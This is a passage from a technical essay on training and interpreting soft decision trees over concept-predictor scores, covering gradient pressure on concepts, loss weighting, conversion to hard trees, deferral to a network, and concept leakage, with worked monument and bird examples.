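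Frosst and Hinton trained single soft trees without a neural network in front of them. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree of depth eight reached 94.45 percent accuracy, against 99.21 percent for a small image network. Training the tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's output probabilities, a technique called *distillation*, raised its accuracy to 96.76 percent. Distillation also raised a tree's accuracy from 78.63 to 80.60 percent at predicting the outcome of Connect Four games from board positions, and from 78.0 to 81.0 percent on a table of measurements of capital letters. The nodes on MNIST had to learn pixel patterns, such as the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. A concept tree gets a much easier input because an image network processes the pixels first.

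### Where the gradient goes

How hard does a wrong label pull on one particular concept score? Take a node that tests a single concept with score $s$. Let $P$ be the probability of reaching it. Below the node, let the true label have probability $A$ after a "yes" and $B$ after a "no". Routes that avoid the node contribute some amount $R$, which does not depend on $s$. The probability of the true label is then

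$$p_y=R+P\,\big[sA+(1-s)B\big]$$

and its slope with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial s}=P\,(A-B)$$

If several nodes test the same concept, each contributes a term of this form and the slopes add up.

Suppose the facade with scores 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 is in fact Baroque. The slopes are:

| Question | Probability of reaching it | $A$ | $B$ | Slope of the Baroque probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
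| Horseshoe arch? | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Pointed arch? | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.27 |
| Solomonic column? | 0.18 | 1 | 0 | +0.18 |

Training will lower the first two scores and raise the third. The third question has the largest possible $A-B$, but only 18 percent of this facade reaches that question. For a Gothic facade, the third question has zero slope, because the style can't be Gothic once the answer to the second question is no.

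Deep nodes tend to learn slowly because of the factor $P$. In an untrained tree with four levels of questions, where every node sends half its input each way, an input reaches a given node on the bottom level with probability one eighth. For the same difference between $A$ and $B$, the slope at that node is an eighth of the slope at the root. $L_{\text{leaf}}$ keeps this factor, while $L_{\text{tree}}$ divides the slope by $p_y$, which helps little if many leaves give the true label some probability, as they do early in training.

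In the monument tree, though, the division removes the factor completely. Each style has one leaf, so the loss on a Baroque facade with scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ is

$$-\log\big[(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\,s_3\big]=-\log(1-s_1)-\log(1-s_2)-\log s_3$$

The right-hand side no longer contains any products, so the third question learns as fast on this facade as it would at the root.

The usual concept loss for a yes-or-no concept is $-\log s$ when the concept is present and $-\log(1-s)$ when it is absent. The label loss on a Baroque facade is therefore identical to the concept loss for a facade that an annotator has marked "no horseshoe arch, no pointed arch, solomonic column". In a fixed tree with one leaf per class, training on labels has the same effect as adding a second set of concept annotations, copied from the path to the correct leaf. The copied annotation is false for every Baroque facade that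 has no solomonic column.

With the questions and the leaves fixed, the label loss can fall only if the concept scores move. A tree with trainable nodes has more freedom, since the slope on concept $j$ becomes a sum over all the nodes,

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial c_j}=\sum_i P_i\,(A_i-B_i)\,\beta\,r_i(1-r_i)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ at node $i$. Training can then change the weights instead of the scores, and it usually changes both. This makes the pressure on any one concept weaker, but also harder to trace, because it comes from every node at once.

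### When the label and the concept disagree

Joint training adds the concept loss, weighted by $\lambda$, to the label loss. Whether that is enough to keep a score honest is a matter of arithmetic. Consider an image in which the concept is absent, so the score ought to be 0. Every route to the true label passes through the node, and the true label has probability 0.9 after a "yes" and 0.2 after a "no". The part of the joint loss that depends on $s$ is

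$$J(s)=-\log(0.2+0.7s)-\lambda\log(1-s)$$

The first term falls as the score rises and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.7}{0.2+0.7s}=\frac{\lambda}{1-s}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s^*=\frac{0.7-0.2\lambda}{0.7\,(1+\lambda)}$$

At $\lambda=1$, where a builder might think the two losses count equally, the best score is 0.36 for a concept that isn't there. It reaches 0 only at $\lambda=3.5$ and stays there for larger values. The table also gives the result for a fixed leaf on each side, with $A=1$ and $B=0$, where the same calculation gives $s^*=1/(1+\lambda)$:

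| $\lambda$ | Best score, $A=0.9$, $B=0.2$ | Best score, $A=1$, $B=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 |

In general the score stays at 0 if $\lambda\ge A/B-1$. This threshold depends on how improbable the true label is without the concept, which differs between nodes and between images, but $\lambda$ is usually a single number for the whole model. When $B=0$, no value of $\lambda$ is large enough.

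The usual measure of concept accuracy doesn't capture some of the damage, because it rounds each score before comparing it with the truth. In the first column, the score drops below 0.5 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.64. For $\lambda$ between about 0.64 and 3.5, every rounded score is correct, but the unrounded scores are still wrong in a way that depends on the label, which is one source of leakage.

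A designer can remove much of the pressure by setting each leaf's probabilities to the class proportions of the examples that reach it. In the imaginary collection, the last leaf of the monument tree receives 25 Renaissance facades and the 10 Baroque ones that have no solomonic column. If the designer gives that leaf probabilities of 25/35 for Renaissance and 10/35 for Baroque, instead of 1 and 0, then $A=1$ and $B\approx0.29$ for a Baroque facade without a column. The score stays at 0 when $\lambda$ is at least 2.5. The leaf still predicts Renaissance, so the tree still mislabels these ten facades. But the leaf now gives their correct label a nonzero probability, so training puts less pressure on the concept predictor to report a column that isn't there.

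All of this assumes that the network can choose a score for each image separately, but a real network can do so only as far as it can tell the images apart. If the predictor could not distinguish the 10 Baroque facades without columns from the 25 Renaissance ones, it would have to give all 35 the same solomonic-column score. With fixed leaves and $\lambda=1$, the best shared score is $10/70\approx0.14$ rather than 0.5, because raising it worsens the predictions for the Renaissance facades. A more capable image network may therefore be more prone to this problem, because the better it recognises Baroque facades by other means, the more it can raise the column score on those facades alone.

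Published values of $\lambda$ transfer badly between models. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model used 0.01, which looks far too low next to the table above, but that model predicted labels with a linear layer whose weights could adapt. Some code also averages the concept loss over concepts instead of summing it, so with fifteen concepts a weight of 15 on the average equals a weight of 1 on the sum. Label accuracy is a poor guide to choosing $\lambda$ because moving the concept scores improves it, so a search for the most accurate model will drift towards small $\lambda$. Images where the concept is absent but the label loss pushes its score up are more informative. If Baroque facades without columns get clearly higher column scores than an independently trained predictor gives them, $\lambda$ is too low.

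*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids the conflict between the concept and task losses by training in stages. The concept predictor and a first tree are trained independently. If the concepts can't separate the classes in a leaf of that tree, a smaller tree trained sequentially on predicted concept scores splits the leaf further. A reader can then see which part of a path relies on true concepts and which part may use other information in the scores.

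### Soft trees on monuments and object parts

The most direct test of these ideas on images is *On the fusion of soft-decision-trees and concept-based models* (Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales, 2024), which joins a soft decision tree to a convolutional concept predictor and tries several ways of training the two together. *Concept logic trees* (2024), from the same researchers, uses that model as the baseline and adds logical rules. The concept predictor is ResNet-50, and the tree follows Frosst and Hinton's design, including the balance penalty, with a depth of four. Each node weighs all the concepts and each leaf learns its own class probabilities, so only the depth is fixed in advance. The researchers trained the model on MonuMAI and on a version of PASCAL-Part with a little over 1,400 images, each showing one main object, and averaged every experiment over three runs.

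To test whether the tree reduces accuracy, it was replaced with a three-layer neural network on MonuMAI. In the independent and sequential versions, the tree and the network received exactly the same concept scores, and the tree did slightly better. The jointly trained tree did best, almost two percentage points ahead of the runner-up. I would not read much into a slight lead from three runs on about 1,500 images. But there is no sign that the tree reduced accuracy here, which fits the earlier observation that fifteen elements are nearly enough to tell the four styles apart, whatever classifier comes last.

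*Concept logic trees* then adds expert knowledge through Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that scores how far a model satisfies a logical rule, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. One rule for MonuMAI requires that every facade with a pointed arch be classified as Gothic. Training minimises a sum of three losses,

$$\alpha L_Y+\beta L_{\text{Sym}}+\delta L_C,\qquad L_{\text{Sym}}=1-\text{Sat}$$

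where $\text{Sat}$ is the overall satisfaction of the rules, $\delta$ plays the part of $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here are simply weights. Rodríguez and colleagues also tried replacing the ordinary label loss with rules, one per class. That brought no gain and needed more passes through the data, so they kept the ordinary loss.

Independent and sequential training gave very similar label accuracy on both datasets. Joint training was the most accurate without rules, but became hard to tune once it had three losses to balance. On MonuMAI, the joint model with rules could match the accuracy of the one without only by satisfying the rules less well. On PASCAL-Part, the rules improved the joint model's predictions of both labels and parts, and its average rule satisfaction was 91.55 percent, about two points above the sequential model's. Its part predictions were still slightly less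 accurate than those of the models whose concept predictor was not trained on the label loss, as expected from the gradient calculation.

Rules can also control the routing. For PASCAL-Part, the researchers wanted the first node to separate animals from vehicles and indoor objects. They defined an animal by parts such as a torso, beak, tail or ear, and added rules that send animals left and everything else right. For MonuMAI, they wrote the rules using the styles, sending Hispanic-Muslim facades into the left half of the tree and Renaissance ones to the last leaf. When they retrained the sequential models from scratch with these rules, accuracy changed little, rising slightly on MonuMAI.

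With these rules, an expert can lay out a tree without writing its questions. The rules fix where a class goes, but each node that routes it there still uses a weighted sum of every concept. Because the concept predictors were trained before the tree, only the tree could adapt to the rules. In joint training, the rules would also affect the concept scores.

The PASCAL-Part results are puzzling because a tree with four levels of questions has only 16 leaves, while the dataset has 20 classes. The paper takes the label from the single most probable leaf, and each leaf has one top class, so the tree could never predict at least four of the classes. (An example in the paper numbers the last leaf of the MonuMAI tree 8, which would mean only three levels.) Wang and Paschke describe a 2024 model by the same group in which all the leaves contribute to the label. That would remove the limit, since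 a class can rank first in the average without being the top class of any leaf, but then no single path accounts for the label.

Nodes that weigh all the concepts are hard to read even when the routing is clear. *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (Ibrahim, Behdin and Mazumder, 2024) partially addresses this problem for ensembles of soft trees by adding a fixed penalty for every input feature that the trees use anywhere. After each gradient step, the method sets all of a feature's weights to zero if their combined size falls below a threshold. On 15 datasets, this cut the number of features by a factor of 1.5 to 620 without loss of performance. Applied to concept scores, it would shorten the list of concepts that a reader has to know, but each node could still mix all the remaining concepts instead of testing just one.

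### Training towards hard decisions

Converting a soft tree to a hard one after training produces a different classifier from the one that training optimised. Several methods try to remove this difference during training.

*Annealing* starts training with soft splits and gradually hardens them. Hehn and Hamprecht do this by multiplying the input of each sigmoid by a steepness $\gamma$ that they increase in steps. An input of 0.5 gives a "yes" probability of 0.62 at $\gamma=1$, 0.92 at $\gamma=5$ and more than 0.9999 at $\gamma=20$. The sigmoid's slope at that input is 0.24, 0.35 and less than 0.001 respectively, so by the end only inputs very close to a threshold still influence the node's training. Early training therefore roughly determines what each node tests, and late training can adjust only how it splits borderline cases.

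Their method alternates between two steps. The first divides the credit for each example among the leaves, in proportion to how much each contributed to the true label:

$$h_\ell=\frac{P_\ell\,Q^\ell_y}{\sum_{\ell'}P_{\ell'}\,Q^{\ell'}_y}$$

In the earlier example of the Baroque facade with scores 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the Baroque leaf contributes 0.054. The Renaissance leaf, now given its actual probability of 10/35 for Baroque, contributes 0.126 × 10/35 = 0.036, so the two leaves get 60 and 40 percent of the credit. The second step sets each leaf's class probabilities to the fractions of its credit that come from each class, and updates the node weights by gradient descent. To choose the layout, Hehn and Hamprecht grow the tree one split at a time from the root, then train all the nodes together.

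They also show that as $\gamma$ grows without limit, $L_{\text{tree}}$ approaches the weighted average entropy of the leaves. Ordinary tree-fitting algorithms reduce this quantity one question at a time, so annealing can be seen as a way of reducing it for the whole tree at once. The resulting tree sends each input down exactly one path and has been trained for that kind of routing. The experiments used tables, pixels and biological images rather than scores for named concepts. With concept scores, steepening would turn a 0.62 for "pointed arch" into 0.92 without any new evidence in the photograph, so the concept loss should probably use the score from before the steepening.

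*Straight-through* training keeps the routing hard from the start, so each node outputs a yes or no when the model computes a label. The slope of this step is zero, so training uses the slope of a smooth function instead when it computes the gradient. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) reports that three recent methods, DGT, ICCT and GradTree, all work this way. This approach produces a hard tree directly, but the gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one that produced the label, and the errors can build up in long training runs.

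Another difficulty arises in the monument tree if a builder applies the trick directly to the path products. The Baroque facade's scores round to no, yes, no, but the path to the Baroque leaf needs no, no, yes, so the last two answers are wrong. Correcting either one alone would still leave the Baroque probability at zero, so every slope is zero and the model learns nothing from the facade. Soft routing avoids this problem because no factor in the product is ever exactly zero.

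Panda and colleagues propose a third method, DTSemNet, which rewrites a hard tree as a neural network with the same output. Each trainable weight in the network corresponds to one weight in the tree, and they prove that the highest-scoring output is always the one that the hard tree would give. A simple construction shows how this can be possible. For each leaf, add up how far the scores are on the wrong side of 0.5 for the answers that the leaf requires:

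| Leaf | Wrong answers for this facade | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic-Muslim | horseshoe arch, by 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gothic | none | 0 |
| Baroque | pointed arch, by 0.3; solomonic column, by 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Renaissance | pointed arch, by 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only the leaf that hard routing reaches has a total of zero, so choosing the leaf with the lowest total reproduces the tree exactly. The totals also change smoothly except at the thresholds. If the facade is Baroque, a single gradient step on the label loss can lower the pointed-arch score and raise the column score.

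DTSemNet was the most accurate method on every dataset in the classification experiments, ahead of DGT and of several methods that search for a tree without gradients over the whole model. The datasets were mostly tables with between 2 and 26 classes, plus MNIST. An earlier version for predicting quantities instead of classes used a straight-through step, and its trees were less accurate on 60 percent of the benchmarks than those of TAO, a strong method that refines a tree level by level. The new version replaces that step with a procedure that starts by combining the best few leaves and gradually reduces them to one. It beat TAO on 80 percent of the benchmarks.

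None of these benchmarks uses the scores of a concept predictor, so it is not known how large the gain would be on concept trees. DTSemNet's nodes are also weighted sums, so even an exact path through the tree can consist of questions without ordinary names. A builder could keep one concept per node and train only the concept predictor. The label loss would then act on a tree that routes exactly as it will in use, but it would still push up the column score on every Baroque facade that has no column.

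## Obtaining one exact decision path, and what it costs

A tree trained with soft routing sends every input to every leaf, and each node weighs all the concepts together unless the designer fixed the questions. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difficulty of reading such a tree to these two properties. Its trees were trained to control simulated systems, such as a cart balancing a pole, but a tree over concept scores has the same problems. Getting one readable path requires removing both properties, and removing either can change the tree's predicted labels.

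### Path mass

*Path mass* is the probability that soft routing gives to the single path shown to the reader. It is the product of the probabilities of the answers along the path. For the Gothic path in the previous section's first example, it is 0.72.

Longer paths have less mass. If the answer shown at each node has a probability of 0.9, the mass is

$$0.9^4\approx0.66\quad\text{after four nodes},\qquad 0.9^8\approx0.43\quad\text{after eight.}$$

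After eight nodes, more than half of the probability is on other paths, even though each answer looked fairly certain. Keeping 0.9 of the probability on a single path through eight nodes would require a probability of about 0.987 at each node.

Path mass depends partly on how steep the sigmoids are, so a high path mass does not mean that the answers are true. For the same photograph and answers, doubling the steepness turns a probability of 0.9 at each node into 0.988 and raises the mass of an eight-node path from 0.43 to 0.91. A builder should therefore compute path mass at the steepness the model uses when it predicts.

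### The whole mixture or the most probable leaf

A soft tree can predict from the average of all its leaves, weighted by their probabilities, or from the most probable leaf alone. Frosst and Hinton found the average slightly more accurate on test data but chose the single leaf, because an explanation of the average has to include every node. In a tree of depth eight, that means 255 nodes instead of the eight on a single path.

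The two methods can disagree. Take the monument tree with the softened last leaf from the previous section, which gives Renaissance a probability of 25/35 and Baroque 10/35. Suppose a facade scores 0.1 for a horseshoe arch, 0.1 for a pointed arch and 0.4 for a solomonic column:

| Leaf | Probability of the leaf | Contribution to Baroque | Contribution to Renaissance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic-Muslim | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
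| Gothic | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Baroque | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0 |
| Last leaf | 0.486 | 0.139 | 0.347 |
| Total | 1 | 0.463 | 0.347 |

The most probable leaf predicts Renaissance, and the average predicts Baroque. If the column score were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the average would also predict Renaissance, even though the path would still be no, no, no. In this example, averaging has the same effect as lowering the threshold for a solomonic column from 0.5 to 0.3. A builder who wants a hard tree with the averaging model's labels could therefore change only that threshold.

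Path mass can show when such a disagreement is impossible. Let the path have mass $P$, and let its leaf give probability $q_1$ to its top class and $q_2$ to the runner-up. Even if all the other leaves support one rival class, they can add at most $1-P$ to it. The average must therefore agree with the leaf whenever

$$P\,(q_1-q_2)>1-P$$

The path alone guarantees that the average agrees with the leaf only if the path has enough mass. The mass must be above 0.5 for a leaf that gives one class a probability of 1, and above 0.7 for the softened last leaf. The path in the table has only 0.486. The average can still agree with the leaf below these limits.

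Hard routing can disagree with both methods, because it takes the more probable branch at each node and never compares whole paths. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) warns that this makes it prone to local optima. For example, if a facade has scores of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.55, hard routing answers no, no, yes and predicts Baroque, but that path has a probability of only 0.18. The Hispanic-Muslim leaf has the highest probability, 0.40, because an input reaches it after a single question. If the model predicts from the most probable leaf, its explanation for this facade is "horseshoe arch: yes", although it gave that concept a probability of only 0.4.

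This problem cannot arise when a path's mass is above 0.5. A product of probabilities can exceed 0.5 only if every factor does, so hard routing follows the same path. For all other inputs, the builder has to choose which rule the model uses and show the path that rule selects. With hard routing, the reader can check each answer separately against its threshold.

### Converting the tree

Silva and colleagues convert a trained soft tree into a hard one by keeping only one feature at each node. For a concept tree, the procedure is:

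1. At each node, keep the concept with the most influence and set the other weights to zero.
2. Work out the threshold. If the node sent an input to "yes" when $w\cdot c+b>0$, and concept $j$ is the one kept, the new test is $c_j>-b/w_j$. The inequality reverses when $w_j$ is negative.
3. Send each input down one branch only.
4. Give each leaf a single label, its most probable class.
5. Remove questions that no longer do anything.
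6. Run the old and new trees on the same held-out images. Record both accuracies and the share of images whose label changed.

Suppose a node's test passes when 0.7 times the horseshoe-arch score plus 0.4 times the lobed-arch score exceeds 0.5. Keeping only the horseshoe-arch score gives a threshold of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A facade that scores 0.65 for a horseshoe arch and 0.9 for a lobed arch passes the original test, with a sum of 0.815, but fails the new one. Replacing the missing score with its average instead of zero can reduce such errors. If the lobed-arch score averages 0.2 among the facades that reach this node, the new threshold is (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2)/0.7 = 0.6, and the facade passes again.

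In step 1, Silva and colleagues' formula selects the concept with the largest weight, which would pass over a concept with a strongly negative weight. The builder should compare absolute values instead. A large weight matters little if its concept score hardly varies between images, so multiplying each weight's absolute value by the spread of its score gives a better ranking.

As with the robot-arm trees, the thresholds from this procedure may not correspond to yes-or-no questions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a tree that separates red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers by whether the concept predictor is less than 70 percent confident of a solid breast pattern. Rounding the concept scores before they enter the tree avoids this, but the tree then needs refitting because it learned its thresholds from unrounded scores.

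For step 5, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) describe in *POETREE* two kinds of useless branch that conversion leaves behind. Some thresholds lie outside the range of the score, so every input gets the same answer. Other branches require contradictory answers, such as a low value at one node and a high value of the same quantity further down. They removed branches with an average path probability below 0.05 on validation data, which reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent. A builder can also merge two neighbouring leaves that have the same label. Conversion changes which training images reach each leaf, so recounting them and updating the leaf labels is worthwhile.

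Pace and colleagues also measured what the conversion costs. Their trees imitate doctors' decisions, using named measurements instead of learned concepts. One tree predicts whether a doctor orders a brain scan for a patient with possible dementia, and the other whether a doctor prescribes antibiotics in intensive care. The accuracies, each with a standard error of at most one point, were:

| Tree | Brain scans | Antibiotics |
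|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum at each node | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| One measurement per node | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| One measurement, threshold adjusted for predicted values of the others | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| One measurement, threshold adjusted for true values of the others | 76.9% | 77.8% |

Reducing each node to one measurement lowered performance by 2.9 and 4.0 points. In the last row, each threshold is adjusted for the true values of all the other measurements, which makes the test equivalent to the original weighted sum. The 0.7 and 2.1 points still lost there must therefore have another cause, probably the switch from the most probable leaf to hard routing. That tree is no easier to read than the original, because its thresholds differ from patient to patient.

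The loss tends to grow with the number of features, which is a concern for a tree over 112 bird attributes. Pace and colleagues reduced it by adding an L1 penalty during training. This penalty is proportional to the total size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. On simulated patients with 15 measurements, it lowered the weighted-sum tree's accuracy by 0.7 percent but raised the converted tree's accuracy by 5 percent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) avoids the conversion by selecting one feature per node throughout training, using the straight-through method from the previous section.

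The share of changed labels from step 6 measures changes that may not show up in accuracy. Suppose that, among 1,000 test images, conversion changes 35 labels from right to wrong, 25 from wrong to right and 30 from one wrong label to another. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 9 percent of the labels have changed.

The meaning of this 9 percent depends on which tree makes the predictions. If the hard tree does, every path shown is the one that produced the label, and the changed labels are a drawback of the conversion. If the soft tree makes the predictions and the hard tree only explains them, the hard tree's fidelity is 91 percent, and it has the same weakness as a tree fitted afterwards to another network.

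### The price of hard routing alone

A study of bridge maintenance gives a clearer view of what hard routing costs, because its conversion keeps the weighted sums. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, first compared several classifiers on 10,000 artificial data points with two features and four classes. These points have nothing to do with bridges. The accuracies on the test points were:

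| Classifier | Questions in the tree | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tree, one feature per node | at most 15 | 57.10% |
| Hard tree with weighted sums | at most 15 | 59.75% |
| Soft tree | 63 | 90.35% |
| Neural network | – | 97.80% |

Moayyedi and Yang write that the soft tree and the neural network offer "little to none model interpretability". The standard tree is readable but 33 points less accurate than the soft tree. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to readability, because the soft tree has about four times as many questions and the comparison includes no standard tree of equal size.

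Their next experiment shows that hard routing explains little of the gap. They "froze" soft trees, replacing each sigmoid by a yes-or-no split on the same weighted sum and each leaf's probabilities by its top class. The temperature $T$ in the table divides the input to each sigmoid, so a lower temperature gives a steeper curve:

| Temperature during training | Soft tree | After freezing |
|---|---|---|
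| Fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

At a fixed temperature of 1, freezing lowered accuracy by 7.25 points, so it must have changed at least 7.25% of the predicted labels. When training gradually lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.01, freezing lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points, a net difference of one example in a test set of 2,000. The resulting tree sends each input down exactly one path and is still 32 points more accurate than the smaller hard tree with weighted sums. The smaller tree's low accuracy must therefore come from its size or from the way the older algorithm fitted it.

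Starting with steep sigmoids worked much less well than reaching them gradually. *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent* (2021) notes, however, that annealing still produces a soft tree, and that the accuracy lost in converting it to a hard tree "can be steep". This loss probably depends on how many inputs still lie close to a threshold when training ends, so it needs measuring for each new tree.

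Freezing removes only one of the two obstacles to reading the tree. Its 63 nodes still use weighted sums, which are manageable with two features but would be much harder to follow with 112 concepts. In the bridge application, an L1 penalty and pruning reduced a large soft tree to a single question:

$$5.72\,s_1-0.663\,s_2-3.88\le0$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of a bridge's steel girders in the best and second-best condition. The rule is to repair the bridge if the inequality holds and to maintain it otherwise. Over 1,000 simulated bridge histories, this rule had an average cost of 1,594 units, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network. The simulated problem evidently had a simple solution. A tree that classifies 200 bird species cannot be this small, because it needs at least 200 leaves.

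### Errors along the path

An exact path shows which answers produced the label, but some of those answers may be wrong. Longer paths are riskier, as the section on laying out the tree showed. If concept accuracy is 94.8 percent and errors are independent, the chance that all eight answers on a path are correct is

$$0.948^8\approx0.65$$

In an uneven tree, the chance of a correct classification differs between classes. In the monument tree, recognising a Hispanic-Muslim facade takes one correct answer, so the chance is 95 percent. Recognising a Renaissance facade takes three, which lowers it to 85 percent.

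Under hard routing, later nodes cannot correct an earlier wrong answer. An error at the root sends the image into the wrong half of the tree, and the label can be right only if that half also has a leaf for the true class. A depth-eight tree has 256 leaves, so a tree for 200 species has at most 56 left for such duplicates. Averaging over all leaves is less sensitive to these errors, because an answer that is only slightly wrong still leaves much of the probability on the correct branch.

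Errors are rarely independent in practice. Without assuming independence, the chance that all eight answers are correct could be anywhere between 58.4 and 94.8 percent. It is lowest if no image has more than one wrong answer, because the eight error rates of 5.2 percent then add up to 41.6 percent. It is highest if all the errors fall on the same images. The estimate of 65 percent, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case.

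Errors are likely to fall on the same images. A blurred photograph, or one that shows only a bird's head, makes several questions hard at once. Saralajew and colleagues point out that concept predictors usually share one set of image features, which makes several concept scores more likely to rise together. The usual CUB labels also make errors coincide. If a network infers the attributes from the species it recognises, as described earlier, all eight answers count as correct whenever it gets the species right.

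Suppose such a network recognises the species in 76 percent of photographs, and in the rest picks a species that differs from the true one in about 22 percent of attributes. Its average concept accuracy is still about 94.8 percent, but all eight answers are correct in at least 76 percent of photographs instead of 65 percent.

This improvement does not mean that the answers describe the photographs better. The two sets of CUB labels agree 82 percent of the time, so if the disagreements were independent, even a predictor that reproduced the species-level labels perfectly would match all eight of a worker's answers only about 20 percent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because disagreements cluster in photographs where part of the bird is hidden.

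Average accuracy can also overstate how reliable a predictor is. If only 5 percent of photographs show a certain attribute, a predictor that always answers "no" is 95 percent accurate but wrong for every bird whose path needs a "yes". The builder should therefore measure accuracy at each node separately for "yes" and "no", using the images that reach that node. The most direct measure is the share of held-out images for which every answer on the path is correct, and it does not assume independence.

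### Letting the tree defer

Some leaves in Schwartz and colleagues' bird tree *defer* to an unrestricted image network. The path then explains why the tree deferred, but not why the network chose its label. The tree's *coverage* is the share of inputs it labels itself.

Their simplest method grows an ordinary tree and then decides leaf by leaf. If $n$ training examples reach a leaf, the leaf defers when

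$$E_{\text{network}}+\lambda n<E_{\text{tree}}$$

where $E_{\text{network}}$ and $E_{\text{tree}}$ count the mistakes that the network and the leaf's own best label make on those examples. The price $\lambda$ states how many extra mistakes the designer will accept for each example that keeps its explanation. (The training section used the same letter for the weight of the concept loss.) Suppose 40 photographs reach a leaf, and its best label is wrong for 14 of them while the network is wrong for 6. At $\lambda=0.1$, deferring costs 6 + 4 = 10, so the leaf defers. At $\lambda=0.25$ it costs 16, so the leaf keeps its label. Raising $\lambda$ increases coverage and usually lowers accuracy.

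This method chooses all the questions before it considers deferral, so it could miss a better tree. For instance, a question might be useless for predicting the label but good at isolating the inputs on which the network is reliable. Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Under ideal conditions, the method's error rate is at most 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points, above that of the best tree chosen with deferral in mind, when both may defer the same share of inputs. (Strictly, the comparison is between the best averages each can reach by mixing several trees.)

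The 1/8 comes from a simple expression. If $R$ is the tree's error rate without deferral, the limit under ideal conditions is

$$R\,(1-2R)$$

which is largest at $R=1/4$, where it equals 1/8. For a tree with an error rate of 5 percent it is only 4.5 points. In general, the limit is

$$\tfrac18(1+2\epsilon)^2+\delta+\alpha$$

and the three added quantities express the conditions:

- $\epsilon$ is how much worse the fitted tree is than the best tree that never defers. At $\epsilon=0.05$ the first term rises from 12.5 to about 15 points.
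- $\delta$ is the loss from choosing the wrong leaves to defer, for example because the training set is small.
- $\alpha$ measures how unevenly the network's mistakes are spread over the regions that a tree could separate. If the network is excellent in some regions and poor in others, $\alpha$ can be so large that the limit says nothing.

The theorem also requires exactly two classes, because its proof relies on the most common label in a leaf being wrong for at most half of the examples. This limits how much deferring there can gain. With 200 species, the most common label can be wrong for up to 99.5 percent of the examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for bird classification.

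The experiments suggest that the simple method usually scores almost as well as methods that take deferral into account while growing the tree. On 15 real tabular datasets, its average score was within 0.6 points of two such methods. Those two did better on artificial data that Schwartz and colleagues built so that the black box was always right on one half and no better than chance on the other.

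For CUB, one image network predicts the 112 concepts and another predicts the species directly. The depth-eight tree reads the rounded concept predictions and defers to the species network at its weaker leaves. At 57 percent coverage, the combination is as accurate as the soft bottleneck model, whose label part has 60,000 parameters. This does not show that the tree alone is as accurate, because the species network handles the leaves where the tree did worst.

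Two photographs of kingfishers show the difference. Both birds get the same answers to the first four questions: the bill and upperparts are black, the breast is not black, and the bill is not "all-purpose" in shape. The fifth question is whether the back is grey. For the first bird the answer is no, and its path eventually leads to the correct label, "Green Kingfisher". For the second the answer is yes, and two more questions lead to a leaf that defers to the species network, which correctly labels the bird a Belted Kingfisher. This bird also has a path of seven answers, but they don't explain how the network recognised it.

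For the 57 percent, the path is a *sufficient explanation*, as defined earlier, because any two photographs with the same path get the same label. This guarantee covers only the step from concepts to label. The answers about concepts come from a neural network, and as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge, a path can describe the bird incorrectly even when the predicted species is right. If a shadow makes a green back score as grey, the tree processes the bird as if its back were grey.

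Deferral and concept errors together can leave few photographs with a fully correct explanation. If each answer were correct 94.8 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, every path had eight questions, and errors were independent of each other and of deferral, about 37 percent of all photographs (0.57 × 0.65) would get a path on which every answer is true. The real share could be higher, because some paths are shorter and concept errors may be more common at the leaves that defer.

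## Leakage, when concept scores carry more than the concept

A concept score can round to the right answer and still give the tree information that the concept itself doesn't contain. A tree that can set its thresholds anywhere between 0 and 1 can use this information, sometimes to separate classes whose true concepts are identical. Researchers call it *leakage*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* both define it as the mutual information between the label $y$ and the scores $\hat c$, given the true concepts $c$:

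$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $H(y\mid c)$ is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, given the true concepts, and $H(y\mid\hat c,c)$ is the average uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores.

Take the 100 imaginary facades again, annotated only for horseshoe arches and pointed arches. The 25 Baroque and 25 Renaissance facades have neither, so the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the style of these 50. Suppose the concept predictor gives them the following pointed-arch scores:

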